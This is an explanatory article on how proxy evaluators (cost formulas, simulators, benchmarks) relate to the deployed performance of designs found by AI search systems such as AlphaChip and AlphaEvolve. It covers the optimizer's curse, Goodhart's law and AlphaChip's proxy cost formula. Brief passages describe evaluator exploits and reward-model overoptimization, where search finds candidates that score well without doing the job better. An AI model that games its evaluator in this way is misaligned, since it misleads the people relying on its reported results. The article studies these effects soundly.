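# Proxy evaluator scores and the deployed performance of AI-discovered designs

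## What is a proxy evaluator, and why are designs not scored in real use?

A program that searches for a good chip layout generates many candidates, scores each one with a formula, and picks the one with the best score. The factory delivers the finished chip months later, and only then can anyone measure how fast it runs and how much power it draws.

The formula in this example is a proxy evaluator, a quick automatic scorer that stands in for measurement in real use. Simulators and benchmarks can also be proxy evaluators. A design's deployed performance is how well it works on a finished chip or in a live data centre. Researchers now use AI search systems to find chip layouts, rules for assigning jobs to machines, and faster versions of existing code. For example, Google's AlphaChip positions the large blocks of a chip, and its AlphaEvolve rewrites programs with the help of large language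 models (LLMs). Such systems choose among candidates by proxy score, so the value of what they find depends on how well the score predicts deployed performance.

### The search loop

The systems generate candidates in different ways, but they all propose a design, score it, keep the best designs so far, and repeat.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop for computer code. A human supplies a starting program and an evaluation function, which takes a program and returns one or more numbers. The system picks an earlier program from a database, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them all in a prompt with their scores. An LLM replies with an edit. The system applies the edit, runs the evaluation function on the new program, and stores the program with its score for use in later rounds. The database favours high-scoring programs but also preserves some variety,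 so that the search does not spend all its time on near-copies of one early success.

Older methods carry out the "propose" step differently. Simulated annealing makes a random change to the current design and keeps the change if the score improves. It also keeps some changes that worsen the score, which helps it escape dead ends, but it does this less often as the run goes on. In reinforcement learning, a neural network builds a complete design and is trained, with the score as its reward, to make high-scoring designs more likely.

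In *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020) estimated that they needed to score hundreds of thousands of examples, and concluded that each score should ideally take a few milliseconds to compute. In *Placement Optimization with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Goldie and Mirhoseini (2020) wrote that under one second is fast enough for nearly any problem. Commercial chip-design software takes many hours, and sometimes more than a day, to evaluate a single layout. At ten hours each, 100,000 evaluations run one after another would take about 114 years.

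Simulated annealing needs even more scores. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues ran it on a processor design with 133 macros (the large blocks of a chip, mostly memories). With their settings, each of 80 parallel workers tries roughly 48 million changes in about eleven hours, which leaves less than a millisecond per change.

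LLMs have lowered these numbers because their edits are less random. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve's predecessor FunSearch used millions of LLM samples and allowed at most 20 minutes on one processor to score each candidate. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and can use on the order of 100 compute-hours to score one candidate. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) set a still lower limit of 100 rounds per search on ten problems in computer systems. Each search took one to eight hours and cost $30 or less.

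Better proposals therefore leave time for slower and more faithful evaluators, but not enough to test designs in real use. Trying one hundred candidates in production for a week each would occupy a live system for nearly two years. Many of the candidates would also be faulty. AlphaEvolve first runs each new program on a small scale to filter out the broken ones, and no operator would want to do that on a service with customers.

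### Four levels of evidence

Evidence about a design's performance comes at four levels: a cost formula, a simulator, a benchmark on real hardware, and measurement in production. Each level generally takes more time than the one before and leaves out less.

A cost formula computes a number from a design's description without running anything. For a chip layout, the number might be an estimate of total wire length, which takes milliseconds to compute. The formula leaves out what happens to the design afterwards. In the design flow that Cheng, Kahng and colleagues used, software starts from the macro positions, then lays out the power grid, places the small logic cells, builds the network that distributes the clock signal, routes the wires, and runs a final round of optimisation. Any of these steps can repair a weakness in the layout or create a new one.

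A simulator runs a model of the system, so it can capture effects that unfold over time, such as a queue building up. It leaves out whatever its builders did not model, which can be a lot. One simulator that Cheng, Liu and colleagues used, for ordering database transactions, treats every operation as taking exactly one unit of time, although in a real database some operations wait on a disk. Another models a cluster of graphics processors in 168 lines of code. This simplicity makes simulators fast. Averaged over 100 rounds, these searches took between half a minute and five minutes per round, including the LLM's response time.

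Full chip-design software also belongs at this level, although it is far slower. It produces post-route metrics, which are the wirelength, power, timing and area of a design after the software has laid all the wires. Mirhoseini and colleagues call the output of such a tool the "true reward". It is more accurate than a formula that takes milliseconds, but it is still a software estimate, made before anyone has measured a physical chip.

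A hardware benchmark runs the design on a real machine and times it. Novikov and colleagues scored candidate rules for dividing up large matrix multiplications by timing them on Google's own AI chips. They collected matrix sizes from actual users, used half of them in the search, and kept the other half as a held-out workload, meaning test data that plays no part in generating or selecting candidates. One run may take seconds or hours, depending on how much of the job the benchmark includes. For example, Goldie and Mirhoseini describe a search for the best way to spread a neural network over several processors that scored each candidate by timing a single training step rather than a whole training run.

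Benchmarks usually leave out the other programs that run alongside a program in production. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018) point out in *WSMeter* that existing load tests assume a dedicated machine, while programs in a large data centre share their machines. Su, Dhanotia and colleagues (2025), a team at Meta, still found in *DCPerf* that existing benchmarks projected server performance for data-centre work inaccurately, or did not scale as production work does on servers with many processor cores. A benchmark also needs something to run on, so a chip that does not exist yet cannot be benchmarked.

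Measuring a design in production shows its deployed performance directly, but chips take a long time to make. The trade publication EMSNow reports that manufacturing a finished chip takes up to 26 weeks, including an average of about 12 weeks for the silicon wafer. The Electronic Components Industry Association (ECIA) gives a similar range of 12 weeks to more than six months. Software can be deployed much faster, but a data centre's load varies by hour and day of the week, so getting a reliable average may still take days or weeks.

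Even at this level, measurements cover only the one design that went live, during the period when someone was measuring, and give no information about the candidates that the search rejected. Unless the operator leaves part of the system on the old method for comparison, nobody can observe how the system would have performed in the same week without the change. Lee and colleagues say that accurately measuring a whole data centre's performance is extremely difficult.

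Developers can combine the levels. Cheng, Liu and colleagues recommend a cascade in which a coarse cost model screens all the candidates, more detailed simulators and then emulators test those that pass, and only the last few are tried on the real system. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for Google's data centres went through a similar sequence, from a simulator to unseen data to the live fleet.

### Correct and better are separate questions

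An evaluator can test whether a design is correct, meaning that it does its job, and whether it is better than what already exists. These tests need different kinds of evidence, and strong evidence that a design is correct can make the claim that it is better seem more credible than it should.

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result concerns correctness. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 that Volker Strassen's method of 1969 requires. Each of the 48 multiplications takes a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix and multiplies it by a weighted sum of entries from the second. Weighted sums of the 48 results then have to give the 16 entries of the answer. Write *u*, *v* and *w* for the three sets of weights. The method is correct if

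Σ *u*(*r*,*i*) · *v*(*r*,*j*) · *w*(*r*,*k*) = *T*(*i*,*j*,*k*), summed over *r* = 1 to 48,

for every combination of *i*, *j* and *k*, where *T*(*i*,*j*,*k*) is 1 if the product of entry *i* of the first matrix and entry *j* of the second belongs in entry *k* of the answer, and 0 otherwise. Each index runs from 1 to 16, so there are 16³ = 4,096 equations. A computer can check them all. Novikov and colleagues rounded the weights to whole or half numbers, which makes the arithmetic exact. If the equations hold, the method works for every pair of 4 × 4 matrices that anyone will ever multiply, including all those that nobody has tried.

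A finite check can settle an infinite number of cases here because the claim is about the algebra and holds for any inputs. A program's running time, however, depends on the program, the data, the machine, and whatever else the machine is doing, and a benchmark samples only a few combinations of these. Cheng, Liu and colleagues measured a simulated gain for their transaction scheduler on five database workloads of 500 transactions each. This is evidence about those workloads under that simulator's rules. The gain may well carry over to other workloads, but the measurement doesn't guarantee that. Similarly, the matrix result's count of 48 multiplications is exact, but a method with fewer multiplications can run more slowly if it needs more additions or moves more data.

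Some correctness checks are less conclusive than the algebraic one. When AlphaEvolve edited compiler-generated code, it compared each new version with the original on random inputs. Such tests can miss errors, and human experts later confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. In other cases, developers restrict the search to changes that cannot make the result incorrect. For example, the rules for dividing up matrix multiplications change how the hardware splits the work but not the underlying mathematics. By contrast, Cheng, Liu and colleagues note that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary rewrite of a database query plan is equivalent to the original.

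### Defining the gap

Suppose that a search has produced a design *d*, and that the existing method, the baseline, is *b*. Let *S* be the proxy evaluator's estimate of some quantity, such as jobs completed per hour, and *P* the same quantity in deployment. Then

predicted gain = (*S*(*d*) − *S*(*b*)) / *S*(*b*)

realised gain = (*P*(*d*) − *P*(*b*)) / *P*(*b*)

gap = predicted gain − realised gain.

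When lower is better, as with cost or running time, the numerators change sign. If a simulator predicts 5% more jobs and the data centre completes 3% more, the gap is two percentage points. A positive gap means the proxy overstated the gain.

Both gains must be measured against the same baseline, because the choice of baseline can greatly change the result. Cheng, Liu and colleagues report an evolved program that rebalances work across graphics processors in 1.51 milliseconds. An open-source program takes 693 milliseconds to do the same, and an unpublished one from a leading AI laboratory takes 19.5. The new program is therefore about 460 times faster than the first and 13 times faster than the second. If someone compared the 460-fold gain with a production gain measured against the unpublished program, they would find a large gap that had nothing to do with the quality of the evaluator.

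The definition also requires that *S* and *P* measure the same thing, and many proxy scores do not meet this requirement. A layout score that adds up estimates of wire length and crowding has no unit, so one cannot subtract a gain in nanoseconds from it. Any score that blends several aims has the same problem. For a table-reordering task, Cheng, Liu and colleagues gave 95% of the weight to one measure and 5% to speed, and a 3% rise in such a blend does not correspond to a 3% saving in any quantity. One can still check whether these scores put candidates in the right order.

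A proxy evaluator can get the size of gains wrong and still rank designs correctly. Suppose it predicts gains of 10%, 8% and 6% for three hypothetical candidates, A, B and C. If the realised gains are 5%, 4% and 3%, every prediction is double the true figure, but A is still the best choice. If the realised gains are instead 6%, 9% and 8%, the prediction for A is off by four percentage points rather than five, but A is now the worst of the three. Rank correlation, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to +1 for an identical one, is +1 in the first case and −0.5 in the second.

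Which error matters more depends on the decision. An operator weighing a gain against the cost of installing the design needs a roughly accurate estimate of the gain's size. The search only requires designs to be ranked correctly. That ranking must include the baseline, because replacing the baseline with a design that scores higher but performs worse would reduce performance.

Goldie and Mirhoseini warn that with a poorly correlated proxy "we are solving the wrong problem", and there is some evidence from chip design that this can happen. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2024) compares a widely used estimate of the wire length between macros with the timing, power and area that open-source design software computes at the end of the flow, and reports weak correlations. The study uses Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities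 follow a straight line, not whether they rank designs in the same order. The results therefore give little reason to trust the proxy's ranking, but they don't settle whether it is wrong.

Even a high rank correlation across all candidates can be misleading. Most candidates in a search are plainly bad, and a crude proxy can separate them from the good ones. But the final choice is among a few leaders with nearly equal scores, where small errors can change their order. Picking the highest of many imperfect scores also tends to inflate the predicted gain.

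## Why does picking the best score overstate the gain?

A candidate can score highly because it is good, because the evaluator has erred in its favour, or both. A search that keeps the top scorer selects for favourable errors as well as quality, so the winner's score is usually too high. This happens even if the evaluator is right on average across all the candidates.

### The optimizer's curse

Write a candidate's score as

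*S* = *V* + *E*,

where *V* is its true value and *E* is the evaluator's error. Suppose that *V* and *E* are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An average candidate then has a true value of 0, and the evaluator is not biased for or against anyone. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or about 1.41.

The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the best score among ten candidates averages 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.2. Since value and error have the same distribution, neither is likelier to have supplied the larger part of a given score, and on average each supplies half. The winner is therefore worth only about 1.1. The same calculation works for larger searches:

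| Candidates scored | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Average value of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The winner's score overstates its true value by 1.1 with 10 candidates and by 2.3 with 1,000. The overstatement doubles, but so does the winner's true value, so the larger search still finds a better design.

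If errors are smaller or larger than this, the real share of the winner's score is the variance of *V* divided by the variance of *S*, which equals the square of the correlation between score and true value. At a correlation of 0.9, 81% of the apparent gain is real, and at 0.5, 25% is. The baseline's score usually isn't inflated in this way, because nobody chose the baseline for its score in this search. Comparing the winner with the baseline therefore doesn't remove the winner's favourable error.

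The effect got its name from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). In one of the paper's examples, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their values have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. The effect is weaker when the options differ in value, because a clearly better option tends to get the highest estimate anyway. According to a published correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007), the average overestimate falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and to 0.21 when they are two apart. The chance of picking the best option rises from 33% to 73% and then 92%. The original article gave the two overestimates as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in the simulation. A search whose top-scoring candidates are all small variations on one program is closer to the case of equal values, where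 the overestimate is largest.

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian statistics before choosing. In the example with equal variances, this means halving every score, which corrects the forecast but doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can change if the evaluator is more accurate for some candidates than for others. A score of 3.0 with an error standard deviation of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while a score of 2.4 with an error standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.9, so the candidate with the lower score is the better choice. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that a method of this kind reduced bias more than existing ones in evaluations at Meta.

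To shrink scores by the right amount, though, developers need to know how large the errors are, which requires measuring the true value of some designs. They can also re-measure a shortlist with a different evaluator, whose errors did not influence the selection.

Real searches also differ from the table because their candidates are not independent draws. AlphaEvolve builds new programs from earlier ones that scored well, so a program may inherit the error that raised its parent's score as well as its parent's real strengths. The table shows the direction of the effect, but not how much to correct the score from a real search.

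### When more search does harm

In the table, more search always helps, because very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. Suppose instead that one candidate in 1,000 also triggers a fault in the evaluator that adds 20 points to its score, however good or bad the candidate is. Any such candidate will outscore all the ordinary ones, so a larger search can find a worse design on average. A search over 100 candidates has about a 10% chance of including one, and its winner's average value is still 1.6. A search over 3,000 has a 95% chance, and its winner's average value is only 0.6, compared with 2.5 without the fault.

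Heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, can have a similar effect without any single fault. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities add up to an enormous total, usually one is enormous and the other is ordinary. So if the error has a much heavier tail than the true value, a design with an enormous score is most likely an ordinary design with an enormous error.

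*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that selecting only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold can eventually stop helping. If the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average true value of the selected candidates goes back towards the average of all candidates as the threshold rises without limit. If the tail of the error thins out fast enough, and true value is independent of the error and has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected candidates instead grows without limit.

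A proxy can correlate almost perfectly with true value and still fail in this way. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a case where true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the proxy's errors follow a power law, a common type of heavy-tailed distribution. The standard deviation of the errors is only 1/256 that of the true values, so the correlation between score and true value is above 0.9999. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected candidates first rises, then falls sharply and ends up where it would have been without selection.

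The harm also depends on the tail of the true values. In another of their cases, true value is heavy-tailed too, though less so than the error, and the harm appears only when the search selects about one candidate in four million. If true value has the heavier tail, a high score remains an excellent guide to true value, however strict the selection.

To check whether real evaluators have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores given by reward models, which are neural networks that rate a chatbot's answers. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed in samples of 16,000 to 30,000 texts, although one sample was ambiguous. Because random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, they also searched for texts with unusually high scores, but the scores they found were modest. This is some reassurance about those reward models, but much weaker evidence about simulators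 and cost formulas, which can fail in different ways. The paper's result for light tails also requires errors to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues caution that in practice they probably are not.

### Goodhart's law

These effects are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four variants (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) and note that they often occur together.

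Selecting for a high score on an imperfect proxy also selects for errors that raise the score, so the best score tends to overstate the gain. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, or the optimizer's curse. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure.

In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches designs for which the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did before. The proxy's makers may have simplified a relationship in a way that worked for ordinary designs, or a different process may take over at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Similarly, a data-centre simulator might assume that jobs do not slow each other down. This may be nearly true while machines are half empty, but a search that rewards tight packing will fill the machines until it is false. *Embedded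 Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Shrinking the scores deals with errors like those already observed, but gives little protection against a sudden change in how the system behaves.

Causal Goodhart occurs when changing the proxy does not change the goal, even though the two were previously correlated. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may tend to be long, so a reward model can learn to give longer answers higher scores. Selecting for its score then yields longer answers that are no better.

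Deploying a design can also change the conditions it has to work under. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that building many windmills can alter the wind speeds the plan relied on. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The proxy understates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the correlation between proxy score and true value was 0.8, but the version with the highest proxy score had a true value of 986, while the best version reached 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not treat this simple model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a high overall correlation does not guarantee that the top-scoring version is close to the best.

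The adversarial variant needs another agent with its own goals, such as a person who breeds cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A search program without such goals can still find an evaluator exploit through enough trial and error. An evaluator exploit is a candidate that scores better because of a flaw in the evaluator, without doing the job better.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

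Errors can change the ranking of candidates only if they differ between candidates. Suppose a simulator ignores start-up time and so overestimates every scheduling rule's output by ten jobs per hour. Two rules that actually complete 105 and 100 jobs per hour will score 115 and 110. The better rule still scores five jobs higher, but the percentage gain shrinks from 5% to 4.5% because the baseline is too high.

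But suppose the simulator ignores the time needed to move data between machines. It scores rule A at 120 jobs per hour and rule B at 110. In production, A moves a lot of data and loses 15 jobs per hour to the delay, while B loses two. A completes 105 jobs per hour and B completes 108, so the simulator ranked them in the wrong order because its error was different for each rule.

Song, Nelson and Hong (2015), in *Input Uncertainty and Indifference-Zone Ranking & Selection*, formalise this distinction. They consider simulators whose inputs, such as the times between arrivals in a queue, come from a limited amount of real data. In simplified form, their model is

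simulated result = true performance + shared error + design-specific error + random noise.

Subtracting one design's result from another's removes the shared error, however large it is. Running the simulator more times averages out the random noise. Neither step removes the design-specific error, because every run repeats it.

Design-specific error limits how small a difference between designs the simulator can reliably detect, even with unlimited computing time. By their formula, choosing the better of two designs 95% of the time requires a true difference of at least 2.3 times the standard deviation of that error. With ten designs, nine of them tied for second place, the best must lead by 3.4 times the standard deviation. A search that compares thousands of near-equal candidates needs an even larger lead or a more accurate simulator.

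Computer architects have often relied on simulator errors cancelling out. Gibson, Kunz and colleagues tested simulators against real hardware, and they write that architects often assume without proof that an inaccurate simulator will still predict trends correctly. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites *Architectural Simulators Considered Harmful* (Nowatzki, Menon and colleagues, 2015) for the warning that relative trends may not hold when errors interact with the technique under study.

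The error can lie in the baseline. Asri, Pedram and colleagues warn in *Simulator Calibration for Accelerator-Rich Architecture Studies* that a poor model of an ordinary processor can lead simulations to badly overstate or understate a specialised accelerator's advantage over it. If a job really takes ten seconds on the processor and five on the accelerator, the speedup is twofold. A simulator that models the accelerator perfectly but estimates fifteen seconds for the processor will report a threefold speedup.

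Whether an error reverses the order can also depend on the workload. Hwang and colleagues introduced seven flaws, one at a time, into a simulator of systems that serve LLMs, then built 29 pairs of problems. The two problems in a pair have the same candidate designs and the same flaw, but different workloads. The flawed simulator ranks the same design first on both workloads, while the original simulator ranks it first on only one. Because the pairs were built to have this property, the study shows that such reversals can happen but not how common they are.

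Hwang and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether LLMs could tell the two situations apart. Of thirteen models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were nearly as accurate as they were with an unflawed simulator. The other eleven were closer to the accuracy they would have had by always accepting the recommendation. A model could also identify a flaw and still choose the wrong design. These errors matter for automated research because LLMs increasingly interpret the results as well as propose the designs.

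### Ranking the good designs

Kendall's rank correlation, or tau, measures how well a proxy orders candidates. It looks at every pair and asks whether the proxy and the true measurement agree on which of the two is better. If *C* pairs agree and *D* disagree, and there are no ties,

tau = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*).

Take five hypothetical designs:

| Design | Rank by proxy | Rank in deployment |
|---|---|---|
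| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 |

Five designs make ten pairs. The proxy orders A–B, A–C and B–C incorrectly and the other seven correctly, so tau is (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4. The share of pairs in the correct order is (1 + tau) / 2, or 70% here. A tau of 0 corresponds to 50%, the share expected from random ordering.

Other rank correlations give different numbers for the same data. Spearman's, for example, uses the differences between rank numbers. In the earlier example of three candidates, Spearman's correlation is the −0.5 reported there, while Kendall's is −0.33. Only Kendall's converts directly into a share of pairs.

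With a small sample, a proxy can also rank designs fairly well by chance. Of the 120 possible orders of five designs, 29 have a tau of 0.4 or more, so a random ordering would reach at least 0.4 about 24% of the time.

In the five-design example, the proxy correctly ranks D and E below the rest but reverses the order of the top three, so tau among those three is −1. Someone who installed the design with the highest proxy score would get the third-best design, even though the proxy orders most pairs correctly.

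A proxy usually ranks the top-scoring candidates less reliably than it ranks the whole pool, a problem statisticians call restriction of range. Large differences in true value outweigh the proxy's errors, but the leading candidates differ little, and the errors in their scores may be as large as ever. In the normal example with equal variances, the Pearson correlation between score and true value is 0.71 across all candidates, 0.38 among the top-scoring 10% and 0.30 among the top 1%. The proxy orders 75% of all pairs correctly, but only about 59% of pairs within the top 1%. Even a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.9 has a correlation of only 0.54 within the top 1%.

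A published correlation between proxy scores and true performance, including those measured for chip layouts, will tend to overstate how well the proxy identifies the best design if the sample mixes poor designs with good ones. A correlation among only the top-scoring designs is more relevant, but it requires measuring the true performance of several of them, which is the work a proxy is meant to avoid.

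## What does AlphaChip's proxy cost measure?

AlphaChip's proxy cost adds up three estimates for a chip layout: the length of the wires, the density of the components, and the congestion of the wiring. AlphaChip calculates it as soon as every macro has a position. Design software then works on the layout for hours and can change all three quantities.

### From macro placement to a finished chip

Engineers divide a large chip into blocks and lay out each one separately. Mirhoseini and colleagues worked on blocks of Google's AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Each block contains up to a few hundred macros and millions of logic cells, which are tiny circuits such as NAND gates. Before the components are placed, synthesis software turns the engineers' description of the block into a netlist, which lists the components and the nets. A net is a set of connection points, or pins, that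 a wire must join.

After macro placement, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, put each layout through the commercial design flow outlined earlier, from power grid to final optimisation (*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, 2023). The software discards any earlier positions of the logic cells and places them afresh around the macros. It also builds a clock network, which carries a regular pulse to every register (a circuit that stores a bit). The final optimisation repairs timing, for example by swapping in faster gates or adding amplifiers called buffers.

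Timing repair is necessary because a signal that leaves one register must reach the next within one clock period. In the San Diego team's 45-nanometre version of BlackParrot, a four-core processor design with 220 macros, that period is 1.3 nanoseconds. A signal that takes 1.4 nanoseconds arrives 0.1 nanoseconds late. Total negative slack is the sum of these shortfalls across the design.

The amount of repair depends on where the macros are. In their updated assessment, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues ran six macro layouts of this processor through the whole flow. The total area of the logic cells differed by up to 3.9% between layouts, probably because some needed larger gates and more buffers than others.

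Mirhoseini and colleagues raised the same issue when they criticised an earlier method that predicted violations of manufacturing rules from macro positions. They wrote that later optimisation can change the placement and routing dramatically and so invalidate the prediction. This objection also applies to a proxy cost calculated before that optimisation.

The metrics that a paper calls "final" may come from partway through the design flow. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues report that Google's researchers said the figures in their 2021 *Nature* article on AlphaChip came from a stage when the software had planned the wire routes only coarsely. The San Diego figures come from after the last repair step. *Placement in Advanced Technology Nodes* (Yu, 2021) explains that engineers must then verify the design before it is fabricated, packaged and tested.

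### How the agent learns from the score

Google released AlphaChip's code in January 2022 under the name Circuit Training. To simplify the problem, the program first divides the block's surface into a grid, which averaged about 30 rows and 30 columns in Mirhoseini and colleagues' experiments. It also groups the logic cells into clusters that it can move as units. In Google's public test case, a version of the Ariane processor, 83,000 logic cells become 799 clusters averaging about 100 cells each.

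The reinforcement-learning agent is a neural network that places the macros one at a time, starting with the largest. For each macro, the network assigns a probability to every grid cell, and the program rules out cells where the macro would not fit. Ariane has 133 macros, so a complete layout takes 133 moves, and the first 132 earn a reward of zero.

After the last move, a simpler method places the clusters. It treats nets as springs that pull connected components together, and it pushes overlapping components apart. The program then computes the proxy cost, and the agent's reward is the negative of that number. A layout with a cost of 0.8 therefore gets a higher reward (−0.8) than one with a cost of 0.9 (−0.9). A second network predicts the reward, and training makes moves more likely if they led to a higher reward than predicted.

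The agent receives one score for 133 placement decisions, and that score doesn't show which macros were badly placed. The agent can learn this only from many layouts, which helps explain why training needs so many scores.

The proxy also influences what the network learns before it starts on a new block. In the 2020 version, Mirhoseini and colleagues designed part of the network by training it to predict the estimated wirelength and congestion of 10,000 layouts. They then trained the agent on up to 20 TPU blocks, again with the proxy as the reward. The agent never receives the timing or power figures that design software reports. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues call the proxy cost "the only apparent connection" between the training and the goals for timing and power.

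### The three terms

The San Diego team gives the formula as

proxy cost = wirelength + *γ* × density + *λ* × congestion,

where *γ* and *λ* are weights. Lower is better for every term.

The wirelength term uses half-perimeter wirelength, which is the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle that contains all of a net's pins. Suppose a net has pins at (10, 20), (40, 30) and (25, 60), measured in micrometres. The rectangle is 30 wide and 40 high, so the half-perimeter is 70. The program divides this by the width plus the height of the whole surface. If the surface measures 200 by 150, the result is 70 / 350 = 0.2. The program then multiplies each net's result by that net's weight and averages these values over all nets to get the wirelength term.

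For a net with two or three pins, the half-perimeter is the shortest length of horizontal and vertical wire that can connect them. Nets with more pins may need more wire, and so may any net that has to go around an obstacle.

The density term measures how full the densest 10% of grid cells are on average. A 30 by 30 grid has 900 cells, so only the densest 90 count. Spreading out components in the other cells does not improve the score.

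Congestion estimates how much of the space for wires is in use. For each grid cell, the program adds together the wiring space taken by macros and the space that nets would need, with separate totals for horizontal and vertical wires. To estimate what the nets would need, it draws a simple route for each one. If the pins lie in two grid cells, the route is an L shape. If they lie in more than three, the program draws a separate connection from the source to each of the others. It ignores nets that lie within one grid cell. After smoothing the results between neighbouring cells, it averages the highest 5% of all the horizontal and vertical values, which is 90 out of 1,800 on the 30 by 30 grid.

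Averaging only the worst areas makes sense because a few badly crowded spots can prevent the software from completing the wiring, even if the rest of the block has room. But the L-shaped routes are fixed, while a real router can send wires around a crowded spot.

### The weights

Google's publications and code do not use the same weights:

| Source | Density weight (*γ*) | Congestion weight (*λ*) |
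|---|---|---|
| 2020 preprint | None: density has a fixed limit of 0.6 | 0.01 |
| 2021 *Nature* article | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Circuit Training default | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| San Diego studies | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The 2020 preprint also averages congestion over the worst 10% of values instead of 5%. The *Nature* weights given here are quoted from Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, who say they chose 0.5 for density because Google engineers suggested it. TILOS's *Proxy Cost Computation in Circuit Training*, documentation from the research institute that hosts the team's code, adds that Google's engineers reported using these weights internally.

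With the San Diego weights, the best layout that simulated annealing found for BlackParrot at 45 nanometres has a proxy cost of

0.054 + 0.5 × 0.711 + 0.5 × 0.936 = 0.878.

Wirelength makes up 6% of this total, density 41% and congestion 53%. Cutting wirelength by 10% would lower the score by 0.6%, compared with 5.3% for the same cut in congestion.

Changing the weights can change which layout has the best score. The table below applies three sets of weights to the terms that Cheng, Kahng and colleagues report for their six BlackParrot layouts. RePlAce is an academic placement program, and the commercial one is from Cadence.

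| Layout | *γ* = 0.5, *λ* = 0.5 | *γ* = 1.0, *λ* = 0.5 | *γ* = 0.01, *λ* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 1.233 | 0.070 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.970 | 1.348 | 0.084 |
| Commercial program | 1.024 | 1.465 | 0.069 |
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 1.057 | 1.452 | 0.115 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 1.676 | 0.072 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 1.842 | 0.078 |

Doubling the density weight from 0.5 to 1.0 changes the ranking only by swapping the commercial layout and the AlphaChip layout trained from scratch. With both weights at 0.01, the human expert's layout moves from last place to fourth, ahead of both AlphaChip layouts. This comparison assumes that the *Nature* article scaled its three terms as the released code does, which it may not have. The annealing and AlphaChip runs also optimized the score with weights of 0.5, and would have produced different layouts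 with other weights. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues reran both methods on two older academic designs with several sets of weights, and annealing reached a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip each time.

The right weights may depend on the manufacturing technology. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, a reply to critics of AlphaChip, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) argue that wiring problems appear at lower densities in technologies below 10 nanometres, because factories often need several passes to print one layer. They say the density or congestion terms may need adjusting for older technologies such as 45 nanometres, and that Google engineers told the San Diego team this before publication. The San Diego team, as noted, says it got its weights from Google engineers. Both accounts could be true if the engineers first passed on Google's usual settings and later advised tuning them.

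### What the formula leaves out

The most important omission is timing. The speed of a chip depends on its slowest paths, but the wirelength term is an average over all nets. Suppose two nets have equal weights, but the first lies on a path that barely meets its deadline and the second on a path with time to spare. If the first net has 100 micrometres of wire and the second has 300, swapping those lengths leaves the wirelength term unchanged, but the first path may then miss its deadline.

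The released agent also has little information about timing. According to Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, the *Nature* article describes giving the agent a map of connections based on the number of registers between two components, which is relevant to timing. The released code records only direct connections.

The formula has no term for power either. Wirelength affects power because longer wires take more energy to switch, but power also depends on how often each wire switches. Goldie and colleagues say they treat area as a hard constraint and do not optimise it. Even if the size of the block is fixed, the area of the logic cells inside it can grow during timing repair, as it did in the BlackParrot layouts.

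The proxy cost also omits details because the program scores a simplified layout. This layout has clusters of logic cells instead of individual cells, and it has no clock network. The cluster positions are also temporary, because the design software places all the logic cells again.

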